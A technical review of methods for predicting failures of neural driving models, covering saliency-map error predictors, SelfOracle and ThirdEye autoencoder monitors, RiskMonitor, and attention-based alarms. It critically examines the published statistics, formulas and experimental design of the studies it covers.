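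The number of failures is also missing. If the lowest steering range contained 50 unsafe frames, the map-trained network caught 21 and the image-trained one caught 9. If the frames were independent, the 95 per cent intervals for the two catch rates would be about 29 to 56 per cent and 10 to 31 per cent. With several hundred failures, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. The gap between 56 and 51 per cent would be clearly distinguishable from chance only with well over a thousand failures in that range.

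Frames from a video are not independent. A model that misses one long bend may be wrong on dozens of consecutive frames, and a predictor that recognises the bend catches most of them together. Several hundred unsafe frames could therefore come from only ten or twenty places. Calculating a sound confidence interval requires treating each stretch of road as a single unit, for example by repeatedly drawing whole drives at random and recalculating the result.

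### What a map could add

VisualBackProp computes every map from the camera image with the same convolutional weights, so the map contains no information about the scene that isn't in the image. With enough data, a network trained on images could in principle learn everything that a network trained on maps learns, including where the driving model tends to fail.

The map can still help in practice because it removes much of the scenery and highlights what the convolutional layers responded to, which may make errors easier to learn from only 54,000 frames. This advantage might shrink with more data or a larger second network. Training details also matter, because the result of the comparison depends on how easily the two networks learn as well as what their inputs contain.

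Mohseni and colleagues do not say whether the image-trained network also received the copied layers, which is a serious gap in their account. If it started from random weights, the experiment changed both the input and the starting point, and the map-trained network's better start could explain part of the result. If it did receive the copied layers, the comparison was fairer. An advantage for maps would then be more impressive, because the image-trained network would have started with the driving model's features, while the map-trained network had to adapt its layers to an unfamiliar type of input.

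The choice of target creates another difficulty. As printed, it is a signed difference, so errors to the left and right have opposite signs. Suppose that a second network sees the camera image x and learns to minimise the squared difference from this target, as PilotNet's original training did for steering. With enough data, it approaches the average error for that image:

ê(x) = f(x) − E[y | x]

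Here E[y | x] is the average human steering for the image, and f(x) is again the driving model's output. Subtracting the predicted error from the model's output gives

f(x) − ê(x) = E[y | x]

This is the steering that the driving model should have learned. Any error that the second network predicts correctly is one that better training of the driving model could have removed. A well-trained driving model makes few errors that a second network of the same design can predict, which helps explain why Mohseni and colleagues needed a weak driving model. Their result may therefore not apply to a good driving model, whose remaining errors are likely to have other causes.

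At a junction, training the second network on the signed error can hide a large error. If the human turns left with −40° in half of the recordings and right with +40° in the other half, a model that outputs 0° is always wrong by 40°. Its signed errors average zero, so the second network predicts no error. A network trained on the absolute error would predict 40°. Hecker and colleagues' labels avoid this problem because they count both turns as hazardous.

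The experiment also leaves out most of what a warning system would have to do. The predictor estimates the error on the current frame and does not try to predict later events such as leaving the road. Mohseni and colleagues suggested that saliency maps might predict failures in adverse conditions, but they did not test rain or fog, which they planned to add in later work.

### Predicting the bend instead of the failure

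Because PilotNet's error grew with the curvature of the road, a second network could predict much of it by recognising bends. VisualBackProp maps tend to highlight lane markings and road edges, which would make bends easy to recognise. Such a network would predict how hard the road is, and it might give the same warning whether or not the driving model was about to fail. Zhang and Cho noted a similar problem in 2016, that their predictor might simply learn to tell a crowded road from an empty one.

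A program can predict large steering errors fairly well just by recognising bends. Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames on straight roads, 5 per cent of them with a large error, and 200 frames in bends, half of them with a large error. A program that scores every bend 1 and every straight road 0 reaches an AUROC of 0.79 on all frames together, but 0.5 on the bends alone, because it gives every bend the same score.

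Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found almost this pattern in a modern driving model. They used the public dataset nuScenes to test failure predictors for VAD, which plans a path three seconds ahead. In one test, they counted a failure when the direction of the planned path differed from that of the human driver's path by more than ten degrees during the last second. The driving command given to the planner, which distinguishes turns from straight driving, alone predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.795. A predictor with access to VAD's internal planning features reached 0.910. On strongly curved paths, where these failures were most common, all the predictors performed close to chance.

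The effect was weaker for sideways errors. The planned position after three seconds was more than one metre to the side of the human's path in 24.7 per cent of frames on nearly straight paths and in 52.5 per cent on strongly curved ones. On the strongly curved paths, the best predictor still had an AUROC of about 0.70. Internal features and outputs can therefore contain some information about sideways errors beyond the shape of the road, but a score calculated over all frames together overstates how much.

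None of this directly tests saliency maps. Mohseni and colleagues also partly checked for the effect of curvature by reporting three steering ranges separately. The largest difference appeared in the range with the straightest roads, which curvature explains less easily than it would explain an advantage in sharp turns. But that range includes steering-wheel angles from 0° to 30°, and the error may have grown considerably within it.

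A useful experiment would test a simple rule that warns whenever the driving model's own steering output, or the steering over the last second, passes a limit. In the two upper ranges of the table, a rule based on the true steering angle could catch every error by warning on every frame above 30°, while the trained networks caught between 51 and 68 per cent. The rule would probably raise many false alarms, but without false alarm counts for the networks, we can't tell how many of these they avoided. The true angle comes from the human driver and is not available at run time, so a fair test would have to use the model's own output, which is unreliable in the turns that the model misses.

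### Error prediction since 2019

Later in 2019, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues described the predictor again in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, as a model that learns from the driving model's errors on a validation set and predicts its failures on a test set. They gave no new results. They favoured such predictors partly because they need less computation than some alternatives. One uncertainty method for PilotNet required 128 runs of the network for every estimate. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the comparison in the table or carried out the planned tests in rain and fog with the same method.

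Other researchers have since trained failure predictors on different inputs, usually to predict more serious events. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, Kuhn (2022) trained predictors on recorded disengagements, when the automated system could not continue safely and a human had to take over. They predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead. A predictor that used only vehicle data, such as speed, steering angle and acceleration, had an average accuracy of 78.8 per cent. Camera images gave 85.1 per cent, and a combination of images, vehicle data and planned paths gave 89.1 per cent. Because vehicle data alone came within about six percentage points of camera images, it is an obvious baseline for any test of saliency maps.

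*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RiskMonitor, the modern method most similar to the 2019 one. RiskMonitor predicts the part of a planner's training error that penalises coming too close to other road users. In the tests on nuScenes, a frame counted as a collision if the planned path came within one metre of another road user in the next three seconds. Between 7.4 and 8.1 per cent of frames met this definition, depending on which of the four planners was tested.

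RiskMonitor uses no saliency maps. One version receives the planner's internal representations of the car's own plan and of other road users. A second version also receives the distances between the planned path and the other road users' predicted paths. For the planner UniAD, this addition raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.90. The second network in the 2019 experiment did not receive PilotNet's steering output, although it would have been easy to provide.

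Xiong and colleagues also report the figures that are missing from the 2019 table. When they set the second version's alarm threshold to catch half of the collisions, 46.5 to 63.1 per cent of its warnings were correct. They calculated intervals by resampling whole scenes, and the interval for UniAD ran from 40.8 to 87.9 per cent, even with 150 scenes. The predictor detected 33.6 to 54.0 per cent of collision episodes at one false alarm every two minutes, and 70.9 to 83.9 per cent at one every 30 seconds.

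Liang and colleagues trained a much simpler predictor, with at most about 2,300 adjustable weights, on the internal representations of three driving models in simulation. With false alarms in 5 per cent of safe frames, it warned of 50 per cent of DriveTransformer's failures, 73 per cent of UniAD's and 71 per cent of VAD's in the two seconds before they happened. The simulator runs at 20 frames per second, so 5 per cent means an average of one false alarm frame per second of safe driving, though false alarms may come in clusters.

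All these predictors need recorded failures to learn from, and good driving models produce few. Mohseni and colleagues weakened their driving model to get more failures. Xiong and colleagues divided the safe frames into groups and combined each group with the full set of collisions, so that every training set had a larger share of failures. Liang and colleagues gave more weight in training to the rare frames before a failure. None of these techniques provides examples of a failure that never occurs in the recordings.

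## Flagging saliency maps that look unlike normal driving

Engineers can also build a failure predictor without any recorded failures. They train a program to recognise normal driving and raise an alarm when the car encounters something the program does not recognise. This works even for a driving model that has never failed, because the program needs only examples of normal driving, which are easy to record in large amounts. However, the alarm only means that something is unusual.

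Most of the predictors described here use an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder compresses the image, which may contain tens of thousands of numbers, into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. The code is too short to hold every detail, so the network relies on regularities in its training images, such as grey road at the bottom and blue sky at the top. The network usually reconstructs an image poorly if it breaks these regularities, so the difference between the image and its reconstruction serves as a novelty score.

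### SelfOracle: reconstructing camera images

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder in this way for a model car that drove through hallways. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied the idea to simulated roads with a tool called SelfOracle. Its score is the average squared difference between a camera image x and its reconstruction x′:

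e = (1/WHC) · Σ (x − x′)²

The sum runs over all pixels and all C colour channels of an image W pixels wide and H pixels high. An unusual frame can briefly raise the error without affecting the drive, so SelfOracle averages the error over several frames before comparing it with an alarm threshold.

Without failures to learn from, the limit has to come from normal driving alone. Stocco and Calzana fit a Gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors of normal driving. This distribution covers only positive numbers and has a long tail towards high values. Its density is

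f(e) = (β^α / Γ(α)) · e^(α−1) · exp(−βe)

Here α sets the shape of the curve, β sets its scale, and the gamma function Γ(α) makes the total probability equal 1. (In this formula only, exp denotes the exponential function and e is still the reconstruction error.) The fitting program chooses the α and β that make the recorded errors most probable. The alarm limit θ is then the value that normal driving should exceed in only a chosen share ε of cases:

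θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F(e) is the probability of an error no larger than e. In one of their examples, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, which means an average error of 15/392, or 0.038. Accepting false alarms in 5 per cent of cases puts the limit at about 0.056, and accepting them in 1 per cent puts it at about 0.065.

A Gamma distribution is chosen because the sum of the squared pixel errors roughly follows one if the errors are independent and each is normally distributed with its own variance. Neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together, so their errors are not independent, but the fitted curve in the example agreed well with the recorded errors.

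The team trained DAVE-2 and two other steering networks to drive three tracks in the Udacity simulator. Each network then drove each track in eight conditions: normal, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. A program recorded every collision and departure from the road, and put the car back on the track. The team judged the alarms in windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as a success only if its window ended 50 frames before the failure, which left more than four seconds to react.

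The results for DAVE-2 show that the fitted limit controls false alarms only in the conditions used to fit it. Stocco and Calzana tried several kinds of autoencoder, and one of the best was a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. With the limit set for 5 per cent false alarms, it warned of 149 out of 196 failures, or 76 per cent. In normal conditions it raised false alarms in 4.2 per cent of windows, close to the target. But in the changed conditions it raised alarms in 13.4 per cent of the windows that no failure followed, and only a third of its warnings were correct.

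A convolutional autoencoder in the same test had an AUROC of 0.82, so it tended to give higher scores before failures. But almost all of those scores fell below the limit fitted for 5 per cent false alarms, so it warned of only 6 of the 196 failures.

Because SelfOracle uses only camera images, it gives an image the same score whether the driving model is sound or badly trained.

### Saliency maps in place of camera images

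*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) describes another disadvantage of reconstructing camera images. Street scenes contain clouds, shop signs and many other details that vary constantly and should not affect the steering. An autoencoder for camera images has to reproduce these details too, so its reconstructions of familiar scenes may be as blurred as those of unfamiliar ones.

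Chen and colleagues therefore gave the autoencoder VisualBackProp maps from a steering network. The network's training influences these maps. When they trained a network on the real steering angles, its map picked out the edge of the road, but the map from a network trained on random angles did not. Their small autoencoder took greyscale maps of 60 by 160 pixels and passed them through three hidden layers of 64, 16 and 64 units, which compressed each map to 16 numbers.

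They also replaced the squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of whether two images have the same pattern of light and dark. It compares patches of 11 by 11 pixels in the input x and the reconstruction r:

SSIM(x, r) = (2μₓμᵣ + c₁)(2σₓᵣ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵣ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵣ² + c₂))

The averages μₓ and μᵣ measure brightness, the variances σₓ² and σᵣ² measure contrast, and the covariance σₓᵣ measures whether both patches are bright in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no correspondence. In an example from the paper, adding noise to a photograph produced almost the same squared error as brightening it (91.7 and 90.6), but SSIM was 0.64 for the noisy version and 0.98 for the brighter one.

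SSIM is a sensible choice for saliency maps, which are often dark except for a few thin lines. Suppose a patch of 121 pixels is black except for a white line 11 pixels long. An autoencoder that returns a completely black patch misses the line, but its average squared error is only 11/121, or 0.09. Its SSIM is close to 0, which correctly indicates a poor match.

The team trained the autoencoder on maps from a public Udacity dataset of more than 45,000 images, filmed on real roads in Mountain View, California. The unfamiliar images were recordings from a model car on an indoor track. On 500 test images from each source, SSIM averaged about 0.7 for the real roads and almost 0 for the indoor track, and the method flagged every indoor image as novel. The two groups' scores were much harder to separate with camera images and squared error, the approach of Richter and Roy. Saliency maps with squared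 error separated the groups better, and saliency maps with SSIM separated them best.

Chen and colleagues conclude that VisualBackProp is necessary to filter out irrelevant detail. Their results partly support this, since maps outperformed camera images when both were used with squared error. But they report no test of camera images with SSIM, the better measure, so it is unclear how much maps would add if both methods used it.

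An indoor track is also very different from a street. In a harder test, the team added random noise to road images. SSIM still separated the noisy maps from the normal ones, but squared error could not. The separation was less clear than before because the lane markings remained partly visible. The team did not measure steering error or have a car drive in either test. Chen and colleagues state that they do not try to determine whether the driving model's output is correct, so their results concern out-of-distribution input, not failures.

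### Adding the steering output

The team's follow-up brought the method closer to predicting errors. In *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2020), Chen, Yoon and Shao replaced the autoencoder with a network that receives two inputs. One is the VisualBackProp map, and the other is a list of ten numbers from the driving model's last hidden layer, just before the steering output. The network learns to predict

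n(x) = |y − p(x)|

where y is the human's steering angle and p(x) is the model's. They call n(x) a novelty score, but it is a prediction of the absolute steering error. The method therefore resembles the one that Mohseni and colleagues tested in 2019. Unlike theirs, it uses information from the layers that VisualBackProp ignores, and errors to the left and right cannot cancel.

Such a network needs examples of large errors, and Chen and colleagues manufactured them. They changed each training image x slightly, in the direction that increases the driving model's training error J fastest:

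x̃ = x + ε · sign(∂J/∂x)

In the altered images, each pixel value is higher or lower than the original by the same small amount ε. In one example, a change too small for a person to notice moved the driving model's steering angle from the correct 0° to 26°. The driving model and the error predictor trained at the same time, but only the error predictor learned from the altered images, so the driving model did not become resistant to them.

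The team tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time. The full method separated altered images from normal ones better than versions that used camera images instead of saliency maps, left altered images out of training, or trained the two networks separately. On images from other datasets, most versions did equally well. The benefit of saliency maps thus appeared mainly on images altered using the driving model's own gradients. Fog and rain do not change pixels in this way, and the experiment did not test whether saliency maps help predict the errors that such weather causes.

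### ThirdEye's average-intensity score

ThirdEye (Stocco et al., 2022) combines saliency maps with SelfOracle's method for setting an alarm threshold. Stocco and colleagues tested it on cars that left the road. It computes a SmoothGrad map for every frame and reduces the map to a single number. For this number, they tried the map's average intensity, its change since the previous frame, and its reconstruction error.

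The average intensity is

h̄ = (1/WHC) · Σ h

Stocco and colleagues expected maps to have high values concentrated on features such as lane markings during normal driving, and lower, more scattered values before a failure. Both changes seem to imply a lower average, but ThirdEye raises an alarm when the score is above its limit.

The way the software scales the maps may resolve this contradiction. ThirdEye uses the library tf-keras-vis, which by default rescales each map linearly so that its lowest pixel becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The paper does not mention this step, but if the team kept the default setting, the average intensity measures how much of the map is bright compared with its brightest point, rather than how strongly the image influences the steering.

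Two made-up maps of ten pixels show the effect. In normal driving, the model depends mainly on two lane markings. Before a failure, its sensitivity is weaker and more scattered:

| Map | Pixel values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, original | 1, 1, 10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 10, 1, 1 | 2.8 |
| Before failure, original | 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 2.2 |
| Normal, rescaled | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
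| Before failure, rescaled | 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.6 |

When attention scatters, the original average falls from 2.8 to 2.2, so ThirdEye's alarm, which triggers on high values, would miss the change. After rescaling, the average triples instead.

Rescaling also makes the score depend heavily on the brightest pixel. If one roadside pixel in the normal map jumps from 1 to 30, the two lane markings shrink to 0.31 and the average falls from 0.2 to 0.16. The model has become much more sensitive to something beside the road, but the score has moved away from the alarm limit. If the model's sensitivity doubles at every pixel, the rescaled map does not change.

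### The frame-change and reconstruction scores

The second score follows from the idea that an uncertain driving model shifts its attention often. Stocco and colleagues define it as the average difference between two consecutive maps:

(1/WHC) · Σ (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)

As printed, this formula does not measure shifts of attention. The differences keep their signs, so a pixel that brightens cancels one that darkens by the same amount. The average of the differences is equal to the difference of the averages:

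(1/WHC) · Σ (hₜ − hₜ₋₁) = h̄ₜ − h̄ₜ₋₁

The score is just the change in average intensity. Suppose the two bright pixels in the rescaled normal map move from positions 3 and 8, on the lane markings, to positions 1 and 10, on the roadside. The average is 0.2 in both frames, so the score is 0. If the formula used the absolute difference at each pixel, four pixels would each contribute 1 and the score would be 4/10, or 0.4.

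The program probably uses absolute values somewhere. A signed change is negative whenever the average falls, but a Gamma distribution has no negative values, and Stocco and colleagues describe all their scores as strictly positive. Their conference slides again show the formula without absolute values. The absolute value of h̄ₜ − h̄ₜ₋₁ would still be 0 in the example, and only absolute differences at individual pixels would register the move. The paper's explanation of why the score works is right only if the program uses these pixel differences, so anyone who reuses the method should check the released code.

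For the third score, the team trained a variational autoencoder on saliency maps from normal driving and measured its squared reconstruction error, as SelfOracle does for camera images. The autoencoder compresses each map to only two numbers, so the decoder can reproduce little more than the typical layout of a map at each kind of place on the track. The error measures how far the actual map departs from that layout. It rises when bright regions move to unusual places, even if the map's total brightness stays the same.

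### Windows and the alarm limit

ThirdEye takes either the maximum or the mean of the frame scores in each one-second window. If a window contains ten frames with a score of 1 and one of them jumps to 5, the mean rises only from 1 to 1.4, but the maximum rises to 5. The maximum is more sensitive to brief disturbances, but these also occur in normal driving, so the maximum needs a higher alarm limit, and it isn't obvious in advance which option is better. In the experiments, F3 scores were on average higher with the maximum than with the mean, by 77 per cent for average intensity, 39 per cent for frame change and 60 per cent for reconstruction error.

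The mean would be a particularly poor choice with the signed frame-change formula. Adding up consecutive changes cancels every frame except the first and last, so the mean over n frames is (h̄ₙ − h̄₀)/n. A map that changed wildly during the second but ended with its original average would score 0.

To set the limit, Stocco and colleagues had the normal DAVE-2 model drive three laps in sunshine, one for each group of tests. They fitted a Gamma distribution to the scores and placed the limit at its 95th percentile. If the fit is good, 5 per cent of normal windows trigger a false alarm, which averages one false alarm every 20 seconds.

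### Results in the simulator

The 349 failures came from three groups of tests. The extreme-weather group, taken from the SelfOracle study, had 21 laps in darkness, rain, snow or fog, or in darkness combined with one of the other three, with the sky and light changed to match. The moderate-weather group had 30 laps with rain, snow or fog at ten intensities, but with sunny lighting. The third group had 20 laps by mutant driving models. The car drove at 30 miles per hour, so a warning three seconds ahead came about 40 metres before the car left the road.

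Stocco and colleagues checked for alarms in the windows one, two and three seconds before each failure. They compared ThirdEye with a version of SelfOracle that used a variational autoencoder, also with a code of two numbers. The table gives precision, recall and F3 in per cent, averaged over the three lead times, with the maximum taken in each window:

| Tests | Average intensity | Frame change | Reconstruction error | SelfOracle |
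|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 39 / 90 / 81 | 30 / 100 / 80 | 27 / 89 / 79 | 23 / 87 / 33 |
| Moderate weather | 44 / 78 / 72 | 34 / 96 / 80 | 34 / 98 / 82 | 23 / 98 / 69 |
| Mutants | 82 / 100 / 98 | 69 / 100 / 96 | 69 / 100 / 96 | 48 / 74 / 69 |
| Average of the three | 55 / 89 / 83 | 44 / 99 / 85 | 44 / 96 / 85 | 31 / 86 / 57 |

Frame change had the highest recall, warning of 99 per cent of failures on average, but more than half of its warnings were false. It tied with reconstruction error for the best F3 score, 85, which Stocco and colleagues report was 49 per cent higher than SelfOracle's 57.

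Much of this advantage depends on one doubtful number, SelfOracle's F3 score in extreme weather. The table in the paper gives 33 per cent, but the published precision of 23 per cent and recall of 87 per cent produce an F3 of 68. The published figures are averages over several conditions, so they need not match exactly, but the same calculation comes within seven points of the published F3 for all nine of ThirdEye's results in the three groups. The paper also prints identical F3 scores for SelfOracle at all three lead times whether it uses the maximum or the mean, although precision and recall differ between the two. A copying error seems likely. If 68 is right, SelfOracle's overall F3 rises from 57 to about 69 per cent, and ThirdEye's advantage shrinks from 49 to about 24 per cent. Grewal and colleagues retested ThirdEye in 2024.

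The fairest test of saliency maps against camera images is the comparison between the reconstruction score and SelfOracle, because both use the same type of autoencoder, error measure and method of setting the limit. In extreme weather, recall was 89 per cent with maps and 87 per cent with images, while precision was 27 and 23 per cent. In moderate weather, recall was 98 per cent for both, while precision was 34 per cent with maps and 23 per cent with images. When weather caused the failures, using saliency maps reduced false alarms somewhat but detected few additional failures.

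The methods differed most on the mutants. SelfOracle predicted 97 per cent of their failures one second ahead, 70 per cent two seconds ahead and 54 per cent three seconds ahead. This decline is expected, because the camera images look normal at first. The reconstruction score on saliency maps predicted 100 per cent of the failures at all three lead times.

### A healthy model as the reference for faulty ones

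The predictor may have perfect recall on mutants simply because it raises an alarm in nearly every window, rather than because it detects a warning sign before each failure. Stocco and colleagues set the alarm limit for the mutants using a lap by the normal, unmutated model. Each mutant has different weights, so its saliency maps may differ from the normal model's throughout the lap, even where it drives well. Near-constant alarms would catch every failure at every lead time, but the driver would learn only that the model is faulty.

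The paper contains evidence for and against this. The authors attribute the stable results to mutants always having a relatively high level of internal uncertainty, which fits an alarm that is on most of the time. However, they also show that the frame-change score spiked above the limit a few seconds before one mutant drove straight off at a right-hand bend. A useful warning should do this, but it is a single example that they chose to illustrate the method.

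Precision would normally reveal a detector that raises constant alarms, since many of them would be false. Here it depends on where the team counted false alarms. The paper says in one place that false positives come from laps in normal conditions, and in another that precision was low because the team measured it in abnormal conditions. If the team counted false alarms only on the normal model's laps, an alarm that stays on during a mutant's entire lap does not lower precision.

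Frame change had a precision of 69 per cent on mutants, compared with 30 and 34 per cent in the two bad-weather groups. This difference does not help to decide between these accounts, because it could arise from the number of failures in each group. Mutants caused about 230 failures, and the two weather groups together caused about 119. If each group had 110 false alarms, the weather failures were evenly divided and recall was perfect, precision would be about 68 per cent for mutants and 35 per cent for each weather group, which is close to the published figures.

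The choice of mutants may have made them especially easy to recognise. *ASE 2022*, the user embengnoob's copy of the project's code page, lists 18 mutants. Eight have a different activation function, the rule that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output. Four have a different dropout rate, which sets how many units training switches off at random, and three have an added penalty on large weights. One was trained with a different error measure, and only two learned from wrongly labelled data. SmoothGrad multiplies the slopes of the activation functions together on the way back to the pixels, so replacing one can change the maps directly, whether or not the car drives worse, an advantage SelfOracle lacks.

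A developer also may not have a healthy model for comparison. If the only available model learned from wrongly labelled data, its faulty maps become the examples of normal driving, and the alarm limit adjusts to them. The mutant tests are closer to the case where a developer has a trusted older version and wants to check a new one. Even then, the maps could differ because the new version is better.

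A better test would set a separate limit for each mutant, using maps from stretches it drove safely, and count false alarms on other stretches the same mutant drove safely. If recall remained close to 100 per cent at an acceptable rate of false alarms, the maps would contain information about when a faulty model will fail.

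## Attention weights in transformer driving models

ThirdEye computes 20 gradients to produce one saliency map. A transformer already computes attention weights in order to steer, so a failure predictor that used them could add very little computation. Several teams have drawn heatmaps from the attention weights of driving models. In 2026, two teams also used attention as a run-time alarm, but on robots that follow written instructions rather than on cars.

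### Three image patches and one query

A vision transformer divides the image, or a grid of features computed from it, into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. From each list it computes a key k and a value v. The part of the network that collects information, for example to produce the steering, has a query q. The network compares the query with every key, turns the scores into weights and averages the values:

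sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

output = Σ αᵢvᵢ

d is the number of entries in the query. The second step, a softmax, makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1.

In the made-up example below, each patch's value is a single number, the steering angle the model would output if that patch had all the weight. The last column gives the steering angle after removing the patch and recalculating the other two weights.

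| Patch | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Steering without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface | 2 | 0.67 | 2° | 1.33° | 2.15° |
| Parked car | 1 | 0.24 | 0° | 0° | 2.72° |
| Lane marking | 0 | 0.09 | 8° | 0.72° | 1.46° |

With all three patches, the steering is 2.05°. The road surface has two thirds of the weight, but removing it changes the steering by only 0.10°. Removing the lane marking, which has 9 per cent of the weight, changes it by 0.59°. In general, removing patch i changes the output by

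αᵢ · (output − vᵢ) / (1 − αᵢ)

A patch therefore has little effect if its value is close to the average, even if its weight is high.

Correcting the weights for vector length, a remedy that *Order in the Court* (2021) also mentions, doesn't help here. The road surface still gets the highest weight and the parked car the lowest, although removing the parked car changes the steering most.

Real transformers repeat this calculation in many parallel units, called heads, and in several layers. From the second layer on, the numbers for each patch already contain information from other patches, so a high weight on a patch of sky may reflect information about a lane marking. Producing a single heatmap also requires deciding which heads and layers to average.

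### Whether attention explains a model

Language researchers have argued about this since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights in text classifiers agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting single words, although those two measures agreed well with each other. They also found very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. (In the example above, weights of 0, 0.74 and 0.26 also give 2.05°.) In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the first result convincing but objected to the second, because Jain and Wallace had searched for the alternative weights separately for each text and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to produce such weights, the results stayed closer to the original weights than Jain and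 Wallace's had. When they used weights to guide a simpler network on film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights contained useful information about which words mattered, although they were only one possible explanation of the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also excluded datasets on which a model did equally well with all attention weights equal, since attention cannot explain much if the model doesn't need it. Kim and Canny's steering network may be such a case, because its error was about the same with and without attention.

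Attention weights can help predict failures without fully explaining the model, as long as they change before failures and not at other times. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports an experiment in which they did not change this way. A language model was told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the average weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it did not. The average weight on the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both. These figures are averages over all heads, so they could hide a difference in a few of them.

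### Heatmaps from driving models

Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, tried to make the attention of a Waymo driving model easier to interpret. The model, ChauffeurNet, predicts the car's future positions from a top-down view of the scene instead of camera images. Other software detects the road users and traffic lights and draws them in this view, along with the lanes. Ordinary attention made the predictions less accurate and highlighted almost everything that might matter. Kim and Bansal therefore compressed the attention-weighted features into one short vector, which left room for only the most important information, and supplied the road layout through a separate branch. The new heatmaps highlighted fewer things, such as a stop sign or the car ahead, and the predictions became slightly more accurate than the original model's.

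The paper also shows a few failure cases, in which the heatmap gave little weight to something important, such as the oncoming lanes at a junction. Kim and Bansal suggest that either the driving model did not use the lanes or the heatmap failed to show that it did. The second explanation is quite plausible, because information about the lanes also reaches the planner through the separate branch, which the heatmap doesn't cover. Kim and Bansal did not count such cases or test whether the predicted paths were worse in them, so the examples don't show that a heatmap can predict a driving failure.

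Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* that the attention maps of CIL++, a driving model with three front cameras and a four-layer transformer, were far from readable even when it drove perfectly. A messy map is therefore not enough by itself to predict that this model will fail.

They then trained CIL++ in the CARLA simulator to put its attention on relevant objects. A mask M marked nearby vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road edges. The training error included a penalty for the difference between this mask and the last layer's attention A, averaged over heads:

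penalty = Σⱼ Mⱼ · log(Mⱼ / Aⱼ)

M and A each add up to 1 over all patches, and the penalty is 0 when they are equal. The formula omits small constants that prevent division by zero. The car needs no masks after training.

The penalty helped most when training data was scarce. With four hours of driving, it raised the share of routes the model completed in an unfamiliar town from 16 to 65 per cent. With 14 hours, the share rose from 41 to 79 per cent. With 55 hours and a harder test, it rose only from 70 to 73 per cent, although the model committed fewer infractions.

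The guided maps were easier to read, but Porres and colleagues did not test whether the maps changed before a failure. If the maps always highlight the same kinds of object during normal driving, a departure from that pattern should be easier to detect. But the penalty rewards the network for highlighting a pedestrian regardless of how it uses that information, so a guided model could produce a perfect map and still not brake.

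Other ways of training also affect attention. *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention* (2025) used gradients of the control output to concentrate a parking model's attention on the target space and its surroundings. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) studied simulated driving agents that receive a list of road users, lanes and traffic lights instead of images. Changing the training reward changed how the agents usually distributed their attention. If camera-based models behave the same way, engineers would have to set the alarm limit again after every retraining.

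### The BADAS-2.0 heatmaps

BADAS-2.0, a model from the dashcam company Nexar, predicts whether a car is about to collide but does not drive the car. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) draw heatmaps from the model's attention weights to show drivers what caused a warning. They average the weights of several later layers, give the most recent frames more influence and enlarge the resulting 16 by 16 grid to the size of the image.

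To test the heatmaps, they checked whether the brightest pixel fell inside a box that annotators had drawn around the danger, using 1,894 clips. A random pixel would do so in 11.5 per cent of cases. The table compares this with the quality of the warnings for the full model and two smaller versions:

| Version | Brightest pixel in the danger box | Events warned of in advance | False-positive rate |
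|---|---|---|---|
| BADAS-2.0 | 52.4% | 91.3% | 4.6% |
| Flash | 72.1% | 89.9% | 9.7% |
| Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 85.5% | 12.2% |

The full model gave the best warnings but had the least accurate heatmaps. The false-positive rates come from a different set of clips, and the smaller versions had extra training on dashcam video, so the comparison is rough. Still, it gives no reason to think that versions with more accurate heatmaps make fewer mistakes.

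Goldshmidt and colleagues scored the heatmaps only on which part of the image they highlighted, and did not test whether they could predict a wrong or missing warning. Their annotated clips would allow a simple test. If the brightest pixel were outside the box much more often when BADAS-2.0 missed a collision than when it gave a warning, the heatmap would contain information about failures.

Reading attention weights adds some computing time because engineers have to switch off FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention that does not output the weights.

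### Detecting when a robot has lost its way

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's next movement. In *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, NaVILA, in simulated indoor environments. A typical instruction might be to walk past the sofa and stop at the door. They designed an alarm to go off when the robot strays from the correct route.

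NaVILA has 1,024 attention heads. In some of them, the weights between the camera frames and the instruction follow the robot's progress, with early frames linked to the first words and later frames to the last. Jeong and colleagues scored every head on how clearly it showed this pattern in perfect runs. They then ranked the best-scoring heads by how much the sharpness of their attention differed between normal steps and steps where the robot strayed, and used three heads in the final alarm.

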